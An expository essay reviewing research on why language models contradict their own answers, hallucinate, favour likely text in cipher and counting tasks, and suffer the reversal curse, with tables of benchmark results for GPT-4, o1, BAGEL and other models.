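In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked what 7 + 8 is, and "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs*, measured how often models contradict themselves in this way by having the same model write an answer and then judge it.

A model that judged every answer correct would get a perfect score on the simplest version of this test, so Li, Shrivastava and colleagues sometimes asked the model for a wrong answer. The consistent verdict was then "False". On other tasks, they showed the model two options in random order and counted it as consistent if it picked the one it had written or had offered as correct. Guessing scores 50%. The table gives the percentage of consistent pairs in June 2023.

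| Task | GPT-3.5 | text-davinci-003 (OpenAI) | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 67.7 | 84.4 | 75.6 |
| Number puzzle | 66.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Persona | 79.6 | 68.0 | 52.0 |
| Trivia | 89.6 | 86.9 | 95.3 |
| Style | 92.6 | 85.7 | 94.3 |
| Average | 79.1 | 77.0 | 75.8 |

Alpaca-30B, a weaker open model, averaged 59.9% on these five tasks and a sixth about harmful questions.

These figures measure agreement, and a disagreement can come from an error in either answer. In the persona task, the model had to write in character even when the topic favored the opposite view. One published example asked for a gun-control advocate's thoughts on the benefits of the right to bear arms. The model wrote that the right to bear arms is critical. Asked who was more likely to have written this, it chose a supporter of gun rights over an advocate of gun control. This counts as inconsistent, although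 the choice was sensible given what the model had written out of character. GPT-4's low score on this task also explains why its average was lower than GPT-3.5's. Without the persona task, GPT-4 would average 81.8% and GPT-3.5 79.0%.

In the number puzzle, which is similar, the model gets a sum such as 4 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 109 and has to change exactly one number so that the total is 52. Changing the 4 to a 1 works, but this solution is harder to find than to check. Many of the inconsistencies here may therefore be bad solutions that the model correctly rejected. The scores show that these models' judgments often conflicted with their own answers, but they are poor evidence that judging was the weaker skill.

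Li, Shrivastava and colleagues also tried to fix the inconsistency. They collected Alpaca-30B's answers and verdicts, kept only the pairs that agreed, and trained the model to make those pairs more probable. Consistency rose from 60% to about 93%, and it also improved on kinds of writing not covered by the extra training. The quality of the model's answers rose by 16% and the accuracy of its verdicts by 6.3%, without anyone supplying correct answers, which suggests that the model didn't become consistent just by learning to approve its own mistakes.

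The repair used essentially the same objective as next-token training, which is to raise the probability of given text. Since this objective removed most of the inconsistency when the model was trained on suitable text, it cannot be the whole cause. Perhaps ordinary documents contain too few cases where a writer gives an answer and is then asked separately whether it was correct.

*The Generative AI Paradox on Evaluation* (2024) tests how well models mark other models' answers. It measures both whether the marks are accurate and whether they are faithful, meaning consistent with the marking model's own answers. For example, a model that gives Sydney as the capital of Australia and marks "Canberra" wrong is inaccurate but faithful, and its error shows only that it lacks the fact. A model that answers "Canberra" itself and then marks "Canberra" wrong is also unfaithful. In the paper's example,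 GPT-4 answered a question correctly and then rejected the same answer. Only this second kind of error suggests a gap between producing and judging, so the share of wrong marks will overstate the gap if it includes both kinds.

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis and colleagues (2025) argue that models can pass the tests we often use to establish that a person understands a concept, without understanding it themselves. These tests consist of a few "keystone questions", such as a request for a definition. They call the result potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Potemkin legend. If they are right, an exam that works well for people may be invalid for models, because it relies on abilities that occur together only in people.

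With this approach, it is hard to tell what a later failure shows. A model might define a haiku correctly and then write one with six syllables in the first line. It may not understand what a haiku is, or it may understand but be bad at counting syllables. Many people make the same mistake. The follow-up tasks should therefore require little besides the concept, and people should be tested on them as well as on the definitions. Some of the Finnish programming students could not explain their own working code, so it isn't safe to assume that people's abilities always come together.

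### Turning a generator into a classifier

Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's errors in writing are linked to its errors in judgement, if judgement means the probabilities it assigns. They want to explain why a model would hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods, even if its training text contained no falsehoods.

For each prompt c, the plausible responses are divided into a set V_c of valid ones and a set E_c of errors. The generation error rate, err, is the probability that the model responds with an error. The model can also be used as a classifier, based only on the probabilities it assigns to responses. Let K be the smallest number of errors that any prompt has. A response is classified as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, and as an error otherwise. Half of the test items are valid responses drawn from the training distribution, and the other half are errors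 picked uniformly at random. The classifier's error rate on this test is err_iiv, where "iiv" stands for "Is It Valid".

Their main theorem holds for any base model p̂ and any training distribution p that contains only valid responses:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − max_c |V_c| / min_c |E_c| − δ

Here δ = |p̂(A) − p(A)|, and A is the set of prompt-response pairs where the model gives the response a probability above 1/K. So δ is the difference between how often the model produces such responses and how often the training distribution does.

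Suppose, for example, that each prompt asks for one person's birthday, there are 365 possible dates, and every answer in the training distribution is correct. Each prompt then has one valid response and 364 possible errors, and the threshold is 1/364. For half the people, the model gives the correct date a probability of 1. For everyone else, it gives each date a probability of 1/365.

The classifier accepts the birthdays the model knows. It rejects every date for the other people, including the right one, because 1/365 is just below the threshold. Its only mistakes are on the valid half of the test, and it makes them for half of the people, so err_iiv is 1/4. The model produces known birthdays half the time, as does the training distribution, so δ is 0. The theorem then gives

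err ≥ 2 × 1/4 − 1/364 − 0 ≈ 49.7%

The true error rate is 1/2 × 364/365, or about 49.9%, so the bound is very close.

The proof treats responses above and below the threshold separately. An error above the threshold is one of at least K errors that share half of the test, so accepting it adds at most 1/(2K) to the classification error. But the model produces it more than 1/K of the time for that prompt, so it adds at least twice as much to the generation error. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid responses it rejects, and their share of the training distribution is exactly twice their share of the test. The model must produce below-threshold responses as often as they occur in the training distribution, to within δ. Few of the responses it produces there can be valid, because each prompt has a limited number of valid responses and the model gives each of these a probability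 of at most 1/K. The rest must be errors, and adding the two parts gives the theorem.

A model can escape the bound by always answering "I don't know" about people whose birthdays it hasn't learned. If this counts as a valid answer, the model never makes an error. It then produces above-threshold responses all the time, while the training distribution produces them only half the time, so δ is 1/2 and the bound falls below zero. But next-token training discourages this. If the training text gives the date, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days has a loss of ln 365, or 5.9 nats, on that answer, while a model that puts 99% of its probability on "I don't know" and spreads the remaining 1% over the days has a loss of 10.5 nats.

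Kalai and colleagues give a more general version of this argument. If δ is not zero, multiplying the above-threshold probabilities by a suitable factor, then rescaling all the probabilities so they still add up to 1, would reduce the cross-entropy loss. A flexible model at a local minimum of the loss should therefore have a small δ. They also reproduce OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, in which the model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning. The match can get worse after reinforcement learning, so the theorem is most informative about base models.

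For facts with no pattern, such as birthdays, the theorem leads to a bound based on how often facts appear in training. Let sr be the share of the N training examples whose fact appears exactly once. With a probability of at least 99%, the error rate is at least

sr − 2 / min_c |E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

If 20% of 100 million birthday examples were facts that appeared only once in the training data, a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. The share of facts that appear once matters because it estimates how often the model will be asked about a fact that wasn't in its training data.

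A model can also judge badly because of how it is built. A trigram model, a type common in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" end in the same two words, so the model cannot favor "her mind" after the first and "his mind" after the second. Kalai and colleagues prove that it must be wrong at least half the time on this pair.

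### Whether the theorem contradicts the paradox

The theorem also limits how badly a good generator can judge. If a calibrated base model produces errors 10% of the time, and each prompt has many more possible errors than valid answers, a classifier based on the model's probabilities will misclassify at most about 5% of the test items. A model that writes almost without error must therefore be a good judge in this sense. This seems to contradict what West and colleagues found.

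The two results do not conflict, because they measure different kinds of judgement. The theorem uses a model's probabilities, while West and colleagues used its choices and its answers to questions, which Hu and Levy showed can be less accurate. The theorem's wrong answers are random, whereas West and colleagues' hard options were near misses built to mislead. Only their easy options, with which GPT-4 did far better on news summaries, resemble the theorem's. The theorem also has no human baseline, so it cannot show whether a person with the same generation score would judge better.

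A calibrated base model that writes well must already assign probabilities that separate right answers from random wrong ones. If it still judges answers badly, it must be failing to use those probabilities when it answers a question, or failing on errors that closely resemble the truth. In a post-trained model, the additional training may also have changed the verdicts. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Tuning a model to do well on these benchmarks may teach it to sound sure when it is guessing.

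The theorem also allows a good judge to produce bad answers. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong date a probability of 90% and the right date 10%. Both probabilities are above the threshold, so the classifier accepts the right date and 1 of the 364 wrong ones, and misclassifies only about 0.14% of the test. But the model still gives the wrong date nine times out of ten. The theorem doesn't rule this out because its bound here is zero.

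### Models that read pictures better than they draw them

Models that both produce pictures and answer questions about them have shown a gap in that direction. Testing these models also avoids one problem with West and colleagues' image experiment, which had to compare pictures by one model, Midjourney, with judgements by another, OpenCLIP.

*GIR-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested such models on 300 animals, plants and places. Each model had to draw the subject from a description that identified it without naming it, and to answer a question about a real photograph of it. BAGEL, an open-source model, scored 0.937 on understanding and 0.295 on drawing, and others showed a similar pattern. The difference between these scores does not give the size of the gap between the two abilities, because the scores are on different scales. The understanding score is the share of correct answers,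 while the drawing score is another network's measure of how similar the picture is to reference photographs, so a perfectly recognisable drawing could score well below 1.

A better comparison uses the same drawing score for requests that name a subject and requests that only describe it. Every model drew the subject less accurately from the description than from its name. Qwen-Image, for example, could draw the Charging Bull when asked for it by name, but failed when asked for a sculpture that Arturo Di Modica cast in 1989 and that now stands near New York's stock exchange. *GIR-Bench* shows that in at least one case a model failed even though it had identified what the request called for. BAGEL can write out its reasoning before it draws, and for one indirect request it correctly worked out that the picture should contain the words "I Have a Dream", but the picture it then made did not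 contain them. When the researchers gave BAGEL the expanded request from its own reasoning as a new prompt, the words came out correctly.

Another task asked for a picture of ducks and dogs with 4 animals and 10 legs in total, which means three ducks and one dog. The best model, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image, got the numbers right in 36.2% of such pictures. Written reasoning raised BAGEL's score from 5.7% to 24.9%, so its pictures reflected some of its reasoning. But on the tasks that required text in the image, reasoning lowered BAGEL's score from 0.163 to 0.120.

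*GENIUS* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests image generators on rules they could not have learned in training. A prompt might define a plain blue square as an instruction to remove an object, or state that an object's weight depends on its colour. Of the 12 models tested on the 510 tasks, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored highest, with 57.19 out of 100 overall, against 26.74 for BAGEL. Across the types of task, Nano Banana Pro's pictures scored between 90 and 97 for visual quality but between 35 and 77 for following the rules. Another Google model scored the pictures, and its scores agreed closely with those of five human experts on a sample of 100.

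To test whether the models understood the requests, An, Yang and colleagues turned the tasks into multiple-choice questions about what the picture should look like. The models often chose correctly and then drew something else, a pattern the researchers call "know-but-cannot-draw". Their explanation for the failures is less clear. In the abstract they attribute them to poor comprehension of the prompt, but in discussing the multiple-choice test they say that comprehension was mostly not the problem. There is some evidence for both views. Written hints about the intended picture greatly improved the results, which suggests that the models had not understood everything. Choosing the right answer from four options also takes less understanding than forming it unaided. However, the hints may also have worked as BAGEL's repeated prompt did, by stating outright what the model had only inferred.

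If a model judges pictures better than it draws them, it should be able to improve its drawings by criticising them. Lyu, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding-in-Generation*, had BAGEL draw a picture, compare it with the request, write an instruction to correct any mistake, and edit the picture, for up to four rounds. They argue that this works better than having the model choose the best of several attempts, because the attempts may all share the same mistake. In their example, the request was for a woman with a cup behind her, and every attempt put the cup in front.

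In the clearest comparison, a test of detailed requests, the loop modestly raised BAGEL's score, from 66.5 to 71.1 for long prompts and from 68.3 to 69.7 for short ones. On a test of world knowledge, the method scored 0.70, compared with 0.54 for the best earlier reasoning method, but that comparison does not include BAGEL without the loop, so some of the difference may come from the choice of model. In *GENIUS*, a similar process of review and redrawing barely helped either BAGEL or Nano Banana Pro. Self-criticism may help more with requests that rely on familiar knowledge than with those that rely on rules the model has just been given.

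These results count against a simple version of West and colleagues' first explanation, that training a model to generate makes it better at generating than at understanding. These systems were trained to produce pictures, yet they answered questions about pictures more reliably than they produced them. But the two abilities usually come from different training. Many of the systems join a language model, which does the reading and reasoning, to a separate image generator. Two of those in *GIR-Bench* use an existing model for understanding pictures, which their developers left unchanged. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that the connection between the parts is too narrow to carry everything the language model has worked out. On that account, which ability is stronger depends on how well each part was trained and how much information passes between them, and generative training does not consistently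 favor either ability.

These results don't refute the formal hypothesis, because it compares models with people and the benchmarks mostly compare models with one another. People also commonly recognise more than they can draw. Most could identify the Merlion, Singapore's statue with a lion's head and a fish's body, from a photograph, but few could draw it well. BAGEL's trouble with "I Have a Dream" is much less like a person's. Someone who had worked out which words belonged in the picture, and could write them, would not need to have her own conclusion repeated to her before including them.

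## Why likely answers come out right more often

The researchers who compared producing with judging took most of their language tests from tasks that people find meaningful. Such tests can miss weaknesses that people don't have. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues predict these weaknesses by considering the problem that models are trained to solve. They call this the teleological approach, from the Greek word for a goal.

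The human back shows how a system's origins can help explain its weaknesses. Our basic body plan evolved for walking on four legs, and some biologists blame our lower back pain partly on the fact that we now walk on two. A doctor who knew only what people use their backs for today would find the pain harder to explain. There may be a similar mismatch when people use a system trained to predict text to sort lists, do sums or decode messages.

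McCoy and colleagues therefore predict that a model will do better when the correct answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. They call this sensitivity to output probability. They also expect models to do better at common tasks than at rare ones that are no harder. They expect the probability of the question's wording to matter too, but less.

Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". This version, called rot-13, is popular on internet forums for hiding spoilers and puzzle hints. Each coded message has exactly one correct decoding, and the method for finding it works equally well whatever the message says.

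### Bayes' rule and the single right answer

We can think of a model's task as finding the most probable output for a given input. Bayes' rule breaks that probability into parts:

P(output | input) = P(input | output) × P(output) / P(input)

P(input) is the same for every possible output, so the best output is the one that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). The likelihood, P(input | output), measures how well the input fits a proposed output. The prior, P(output), is the probability of that output as a piece of text, regardless of the input.

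In a cipher, the likelihood alone should determine the answer. Only "stay" becomes "fgnl" in rot-13, so the likelihood is 1 for "stay" and 0 for every other answer, and zero multiplied by any prior is still zero. But a network that has learned from examples will rarely estimate a likelihood as exactly zero, and once a wrong answer has even a small likelihood, its prior affects the result.

Suppose that, by a model's imperfect estimate, the input fits the right answer with a likelihood of 0.9 and a wrong answer with a likelihood of 0.01. If the two answers are equally common as text, the right one wins by 90 to 1. If the wrong answer is 1,000 times more common, the comparison becomes

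wrong : right = (0.01 × 1,000) : (0.9 × 1) = 10 : 0.9 ≈ 11 : 1

and the wrong answer wins. If the right answer is the one that is 1,000 times more common, it wins by 90,000 to 1. The model knows the cipher equally well in all three cases, but its imperfect knowledge causes an error only when the right answer is rare. To get the rare answer right, it would have to estimate the wrong answer's likelihood at less than 0.0009, under a tenth of what it was.

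McCoy and colleagues argue that the training problem has the form of combining a likelihood with a prior, so a system that solves it approximately should show the same bias. They do not claim that a model actually calculates either quantity. The bias is also useful during training. After "building a bridge of their", the word "own" is far more common than "owl", so a model that is unsure which one a coded word stands for will usually lower its loss by favouring "own".

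McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) derive the other predictions from the same formula in the peer-reviewed version of the work, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*. They argue that a model will estimate the likelihood less accurately for tasks it has rarely seen, which gives the prior more influence. Rare inputs can have the same effect, but networks often generalise well to new inputs of a familiar kind, which is easier than generalising to a new task.

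### Likely and unlikely answers

The 2023 experiments used eleven tasks, including ciphers, counting, sorting, multiplication and recalling birthdays. Most can be solved with a simple, exact method. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks that involve unusual text because they needed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make enough mistakes to compare.

For several tasks, they prepared three sets of 100 sentences. The high-probability sentences came from Global Voices, a news site. For the medium set, they replaced some of the words with grammatical but unlikely ones, each with the same number of letters and tokens as the original. For the low set, they shuffled the words of the medium sentences, leaving only the first and last in place. One sentence went through these stages:

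- High: "Are they now building a bridge of their own?"
- Medium: "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?"
- Low: "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"

A person decoding a cipher letter by letter does the same amount of work on all three. The table shows how often GPT-4 was exactly right. In the acronym task, GPT-4 had to join the first letters of a list of words to form a real word, either common or rare.

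| Task | Likely answer | Unlikely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a sentence from rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Put a reversed sentence back in order | 97% | 53% |
| Translate Pig Latin into English | 83% | 28% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Form an acronym | 76% | 67% |

With 100 sentences in a set, chance could easily move a score by several points, but it would not produce a gap of 38. The article-swapping result looks the most dramatic but is harder to interpret, because the input and output are nearly the same text, so an unlikely output comes with an unlikely input. Further experiments suggested that the output's likelihood mattered more. The acronym effect is much smaller than the others but was statistically significant.

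The pattern also appeared in models from companies other than OpenAI. In the 2024 version, McCoy and colleagues added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0, and output probability had a significant effect in nearly every case. The exceptions were Claude 3 on acronyms and Gemini 1.0 on ciphers, where Gemini got nothing right at any level.

*Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) reports that GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when there were 30, but only 17% of the time when there were 29. The number 30 is more common in text than 29. Counting to 30 one by one requires counting to 29 first, so GPT-4 was probably estimating the length of the list and then giving a common number near its estimate.

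The Bayesian account predicts which wrong answers a model will give, so the errors are perhaps the best evidence for it. McCoy and colleagues changed one word in each of the likely sentences to a similar but implausible word, then encoded the result in rot-13. In a question about whether people were building a bridge of their "owl", GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave the more plausible sentence more often than the correct one.

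With rot-10, a shift that people rarely use, GPT-4's answers often had almost no connection with the message. It decoded one sentence, about a professor who founded a newspaper, as the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech. The formula predicts such errors when a model has learned very little about a cipher. The likelihoods are then nearly the same for every answer, so the model produces the most familiar text.

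Other errors fit this pattern less well. In a rot-2 message, GPT-4 turned "decision" into "decryption", a much rarer word. McCoy and colleagues think this happened because the instructions mentioned a cipher, which made related words more likely. That is plausible, but it would mean that an answer's overall frequency on the internet is only a rough guide to its probability in a particular conversation.

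### Common and rare versions of a task

McCoy and colleagues tested the effect of task frequency by comparing common tasks with rare variants that were about as simple. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy.

| Common version | Rare version | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | Decode rot-2 | 51% | 2% |
| Translate into the commonest form of Pig Latin | Translate into a rare form of Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |
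| Join the first letters of a list of words | Join the second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Multiply by 9/5 and add 32 | Multiply by 7/5 and add 31 | 33% | 0% |
| Sort words alphabetically | Sort words in reverse alphabetical order | 80% | 32% |

The cipher results are especially hard to explain by the difficulty of the task. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but 2% with a shift of 2. It scored below 3% on every shift other than 1, 3 and 13. Nothing about the alphabet makes a shift of 2 harder than both 1 and 3, but text about ciphers often uses a shift of 1 as the simplest example and a shift of 3 because Julius Caesar used it.

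Frequency does not explain all of these results. Rot-13 was by far the most common shift in the web text that McCoy and colleagues sampled, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. They suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from their sample, but they could not check this. They also found that Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, so it had apparently learned a more general method, though its accuracy was still noticeably higher with a shift of 13.

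Pig Latin is a children's word game in which "frogs" becomes "ogsfray". Its variants differ only in the syllable they add to words beginning with a vowel, which may be "way", "ay", "yay" or "hay". In a large collection of text, the "way" variant appeared 68 times and the "hay" variant 8 times, with the others in between. GPT-4 translated into Pig Latin more accurately when the variant was more common. Frequency had no clear effect on translation back into English, possibly because deleting an unfamiliar ending is easier than producing one.

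The sorting results need more cautious interpretation, since people also find the alphabet harder backwards. McCoy and colleagues therefore asked GPT-4 to sort numbers, because ascending and descending order are mentioned about equally often in text. It scored 82% for ascending order and 80% for descending. This fits the frequency account, but most people also find counting down easier than reciting the alphabet backwards.

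The arithmetic function with the higher score converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. The gap remained when both functions had to produce the same answers, so it was not due to the rare function's answers being unusual numbers. In that test, GPT-4 scored 44% on the common function and 0% on the rare one. It did even better on the common function when the prompt mentioned temperatures. But adding an uninformative sentence, which said only that the task was to return an answer based on an input, also helped. Some of the improvement may come from wording that has little to do with how common the task is.

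In a separate study, *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern by changing the rules of familiar tasks. They gave four models, including GPT-4, eleven altered tasks, such as adding numbers in base 9, using a version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, and judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. The models usually did better than chance under the new rules, but consistently and substantially worse than under the normal ones.

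A model might fail at such a task because it ignored the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added easy questions that depended on the rule, such as which number follows 8 in base 9 (the answer is 10). A model that answers these correctly but still adds badly has understood the rule well enough to use it in a simple case. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

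People would probably do worse under the new rules too. An accountant who has added in base 10 all her life may well make mistakes in base 9, even though the method is the same. Without people's scores for comparison, we can't tell whether the models' scores fell unusually far.

If a colleague decodes a long message in rot-13, we can reasonably infer that she understands how to shift letters and could also decode rot-2, perhaps more slowly. The cipher results show that we can't infer the same from GPT-4's success with rot-13. West and colleagues had this kind of mismatch between models and people in mind.

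### Why the question matters less than the answer

The probability of the input should matter most when the model needs a fact it could have learned only by seeing that input in training, such as a person's birthday. GPT-4 gave the right date for 99% of the public figures mentioned most often in web text and for 23% of those mentioned least.

Most of the other tasks have a rule that applies to any input, and on those tasks the probability of the input had little or no effect on accuracy. GPT-4 encoded 21% of likely sentences correctly in rot-13, compared with 11% of unlikely ones. It showed no significant difference between likely and unlikely inputs when reversing sentences, translating into Pig Latin or forming acronyms.

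Encoding and decoding in rot-13 are the same operation, because the alphabet has 26 letters and shifting by 13 twice returns every letter to where it started. The two tasks differ only in whether the ordinary English is in the question or in the answer. With likely sentences, GPT-4 decoded correctly 51% of the time and encoded correctly 21% of the time. Reversing a sentence is also its own inverse, and GPT-4 scored 97% when the answer was in normal order and 86% when it was backwards.

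McCoy and colleagues claim that some tasks and answers are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. They mostly used plain requests, without asking for intermediate steps, and expected better prompts and larger models to raise the scores. Higher scores would not contradict their account as long as the same differences reappeared wherever the models still made mistakes. Improvements in models are therefore less likely to disprove this claim than a claim that some tasks are impossible, but it also becomes harder to test as scores approach 100%.

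The experiments are good evidence that the statistics of the training text affect how models do exact tasks, but they do not show that predicting the text one token at a time causes the effect. McCoy and colleagues accept that any system that models the distribution of text would probably be sensitive to output probability, and that almost any system that learns statistically would be sensitive to task frequency. A network trained to fill in missing words, for example, might make many of the same mistakes.

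### Writing out the steps

If GPT-4 makes mistakes because it guesses at a whole message, having it decode one letter at a time might help. Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024), in *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, tested this with seven-letter strings, all two tokens long. The strings ranged in probability from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". The prompt showed GPT-4 how to write down each decoded letter before giving the full answer.

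GPT-4 averaged 32% accuracy across all 25 shifts with these written steps, but got nothing right at most shifts without them. In rot-13, its accuracy was 70% for common words and 26% for nonsense, and the written steps help show where this difference came from. The table covers 100 examples of each kind.

| Written steps | Final answer | Common words | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 15 | 7 |
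| Correct | Wrong | 1 | 9 |
| Wrong | Correct | 55 | 19 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 29 | 65 |

GPT-4 decoded every letter correctly in 16 of the 100 common words and 16 of the 100 nonsense strings. The difference arose when it combined the letters into a final answer. It gave the right answer for 55 of the common words despite having letters wrong, and it gave a wrong answer for 9 of the 16 nonsense strings whose letters it had decoded correctly. The bias towards likely text thus corrected many errors and introduced others. However, the count of fully correct decodings doesn't distinguish one wrong letter from several, so GPT-4's letters may have been closer to correct for the common words.

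How often GPT-4 recovered from faulty steps depended partly on the task. It recovered in 55 of the common cases with rot-13, but in 34 with a shift of 4, which is much rarer. Prabhakar and colleagues suggest that in rot-13 it could also draw on a memorised link between the coded word and the original, which was not available for the rarer cipher.

GPT-4 could do the underlying calculation, since it was nearly perfect on an equivalent task that used numbers instead of letters. Its errors with letters also looked partly like mistakes in a real calculation. Apart from the peak at 13, accuracy tended to fall as the shift grew towards the middle of the range and then recover towards 25, which is the same as moving one letter in the other direction. Someone counting through the alphabet by the shorter route would also find the middle shifts hardest. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4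 was using an unreliable form of reasoning, influenced by both memory and the probability of the answer. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

To help, the steps also had to put the letters in the text that GPT-4 was continuing. When the prompt told it to work out each letter silently and write an asterisk in its place, the benefit disappeared.

GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, later showed both results in one answer. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), it had to decode "udnler coptzh" with a shift of 3. The correct answer is "rakibo zlmqwe", but GPT-4o wrote "ranker zlmqwe". It decoded the second nonsense word correctly but changed the first into an English word.

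### A model trained to reason

These models all needed a prompt to write out steps. OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, had learned to write them out through reinforcement learning. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave o1 some of the same tests in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*.

o1 did much better than GPT-4 overall, but output probability still mattered in all four tasks tested. In the cipher task, o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, compared with 13% and 51% for GPT-4. The gap between the least and most likely answers did not shrink.

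On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 did about equally well on both versions, which at first suggested that task frequency no longer mattered. For acronyms, it scored 100% using the words' first letters and 99.9% using their second letters. But scores this high leave little room for a difference to appear, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder.

In one harder test, every word in the list to be sorted began with "i", so o1 had to compare later letters. It now did substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse alphabetical order. The other harder test used less likely messages. o1 had decoded likely messages equally well in rot-13 and rot-12, but it decoded these better in rot-13. Rot-12 is no more complicated than rot-13 but is far less common.

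OpenAI did not show users o1's chain of thought, but it did report its length in tokens. In all four tasks, o1 tended to use more tokens when the answer was unlikely. It also used far more tokens on the rare cipher and the rare kind of acronym than on the common versions, although its accuracy was almost the same. In the other three pairs of tasks, the token counts for the rare and common versions were similar.

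McCoy and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the effect persisted. A model may still favour likely text as it writes, as GPT-4 did when it assembled its decoded letters. It may also choose among several lines of reasoning partly by how plausible their answers look, and so reject a correct answer that looks odd. They could not test either explanation because the reasoning was hidden. The results also do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, since o1 probably had a great deal of next-token training too.

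A brief search found no repeat of these tests on reasoning models from 2025 or 2026, so current systems may not have gaps of the same size. *CipherBank* (2025), which tested DeepSeek-R1 and other models on several kinds of cipher, reports that they often got names wrong in two of the harder ones. A bias towards likely text would produce such errors, because names are difficult to guess from context. But names might be hard to decode for other reasons, and a breakdown of errors by type cannot show which cause is responsible.

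McCoy and colleagues suggest letting a model run computer code, which might remove much of the problem, but they did not test this. A program can shift letters by 2 places as reliably as by 13, and it is no more likely to return "own" than "owl". The model would still have to copy the coded message into the program correctly and report the result without changing it, and both steps could involve writing unlikely text.

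### Whether people show the same effects

McCoy and colleagues did not test people on their tasks, but they suspect that people show most of the same effects to a lesser degree. Some evidence supports this. In one experiment they cite, people who read "The mother gave the candle the daughter" often took it to mean that the daughter received the candle. McCoy and colleagues think people decoding the message about the bridge might well write "own" for "owl" too.

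People can also be swayed by plausibility when they should ignore it. Ku and colleagues describe a well-known finding that people are more likely to judge an argument valid when they agree with its conclusion, although validity depends only on whether the conclusion follows from the premises. Language models show the same bias. So being influenced by probability doesn't by itself make a model's reasoning unlike a person's.

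People would differ more from the models in how they handle the rare versions of the tasks. Someone with a pencil and a copy of the alphabet can use the same method to decode rot-2 and rot-13, whether the message is nonsense or a news report. She might work more slowly without familiar words to help her, but her accuracy should not fall from 51% to 2% because the shift is unusual. On the easier tests, o1 was closer to this pattern than GPT-4 had been, since it sometimes used more tokens on a rare task and still got it right.

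She would probably also notice that the task was difficult. In September 2023, McCoy and colleagues collected 15 wrong answers from the online version of GPT-4, five each from counting, article swapping and decoding rot-10, and asked it to rate how hard each question had been on a scale from 1 to 10. GPT-4 rated all 15 questions a 1. After miscounting a list of 29 letters as 28, it wrote that counting characters was "a straightforward task for a computer program".

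## Facts learned in one direction

GPT-4's success with a cipher depended on how often people had used that cipher, and its ability to recall a fact could depend on the order in which people had written it. In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named this kind of failure in *The Reversal Curse*. A model that has learned from sentences of the form "A is B" may be unable to answer when given B and asked for A.

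When someone can name Tom Cruise's mother, we assume they know how the two people are related and could also name her son if given her name. We can't safely assume this of a language model, and the training loss may explain why.

### The term missing from the loss

Berglund and colleagues invented people for their experiments, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*. If each word is one token, the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal Melodies" adds five terms to the cross-entropy loss.

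| Token to predict | Loss term |
|---|---|
| Uriah | −ln P(Uriah) |
| Hawthorne | −ln P(Hawthorne \| Uriah) |
| composed | −ln P(composed \| Uriah Hawthorne) |
| Abyssal | −ln P(Abyssal \| Uriah Hawthorne composed) |
| Melodies | −ln P(Melodies \| Uriah Hawthorne composed Abyssal) |

The composer's name is the target only in the first two terms, before any of the title has appeared. To answer "Who composed Abyssal Melodies?", the model must give "Uriah" a high probability when the title is in the context, and none of the five terms contains that probability. A sentence such as "Abyssal Melodies was composed by Uriah Hawthorne" would supply it, but only if the training data included one.

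Training on the first sentence might still help indirectly, because the same parameters produce all of a model's predictions. Berglund and colleagues sketch why it may not. The update may change the network's representation of Uriah Hawthorne to include information about his work. It would make sense to change the representation of the work too, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted the title from the name, not on whether it will later need to predict the name from the title.

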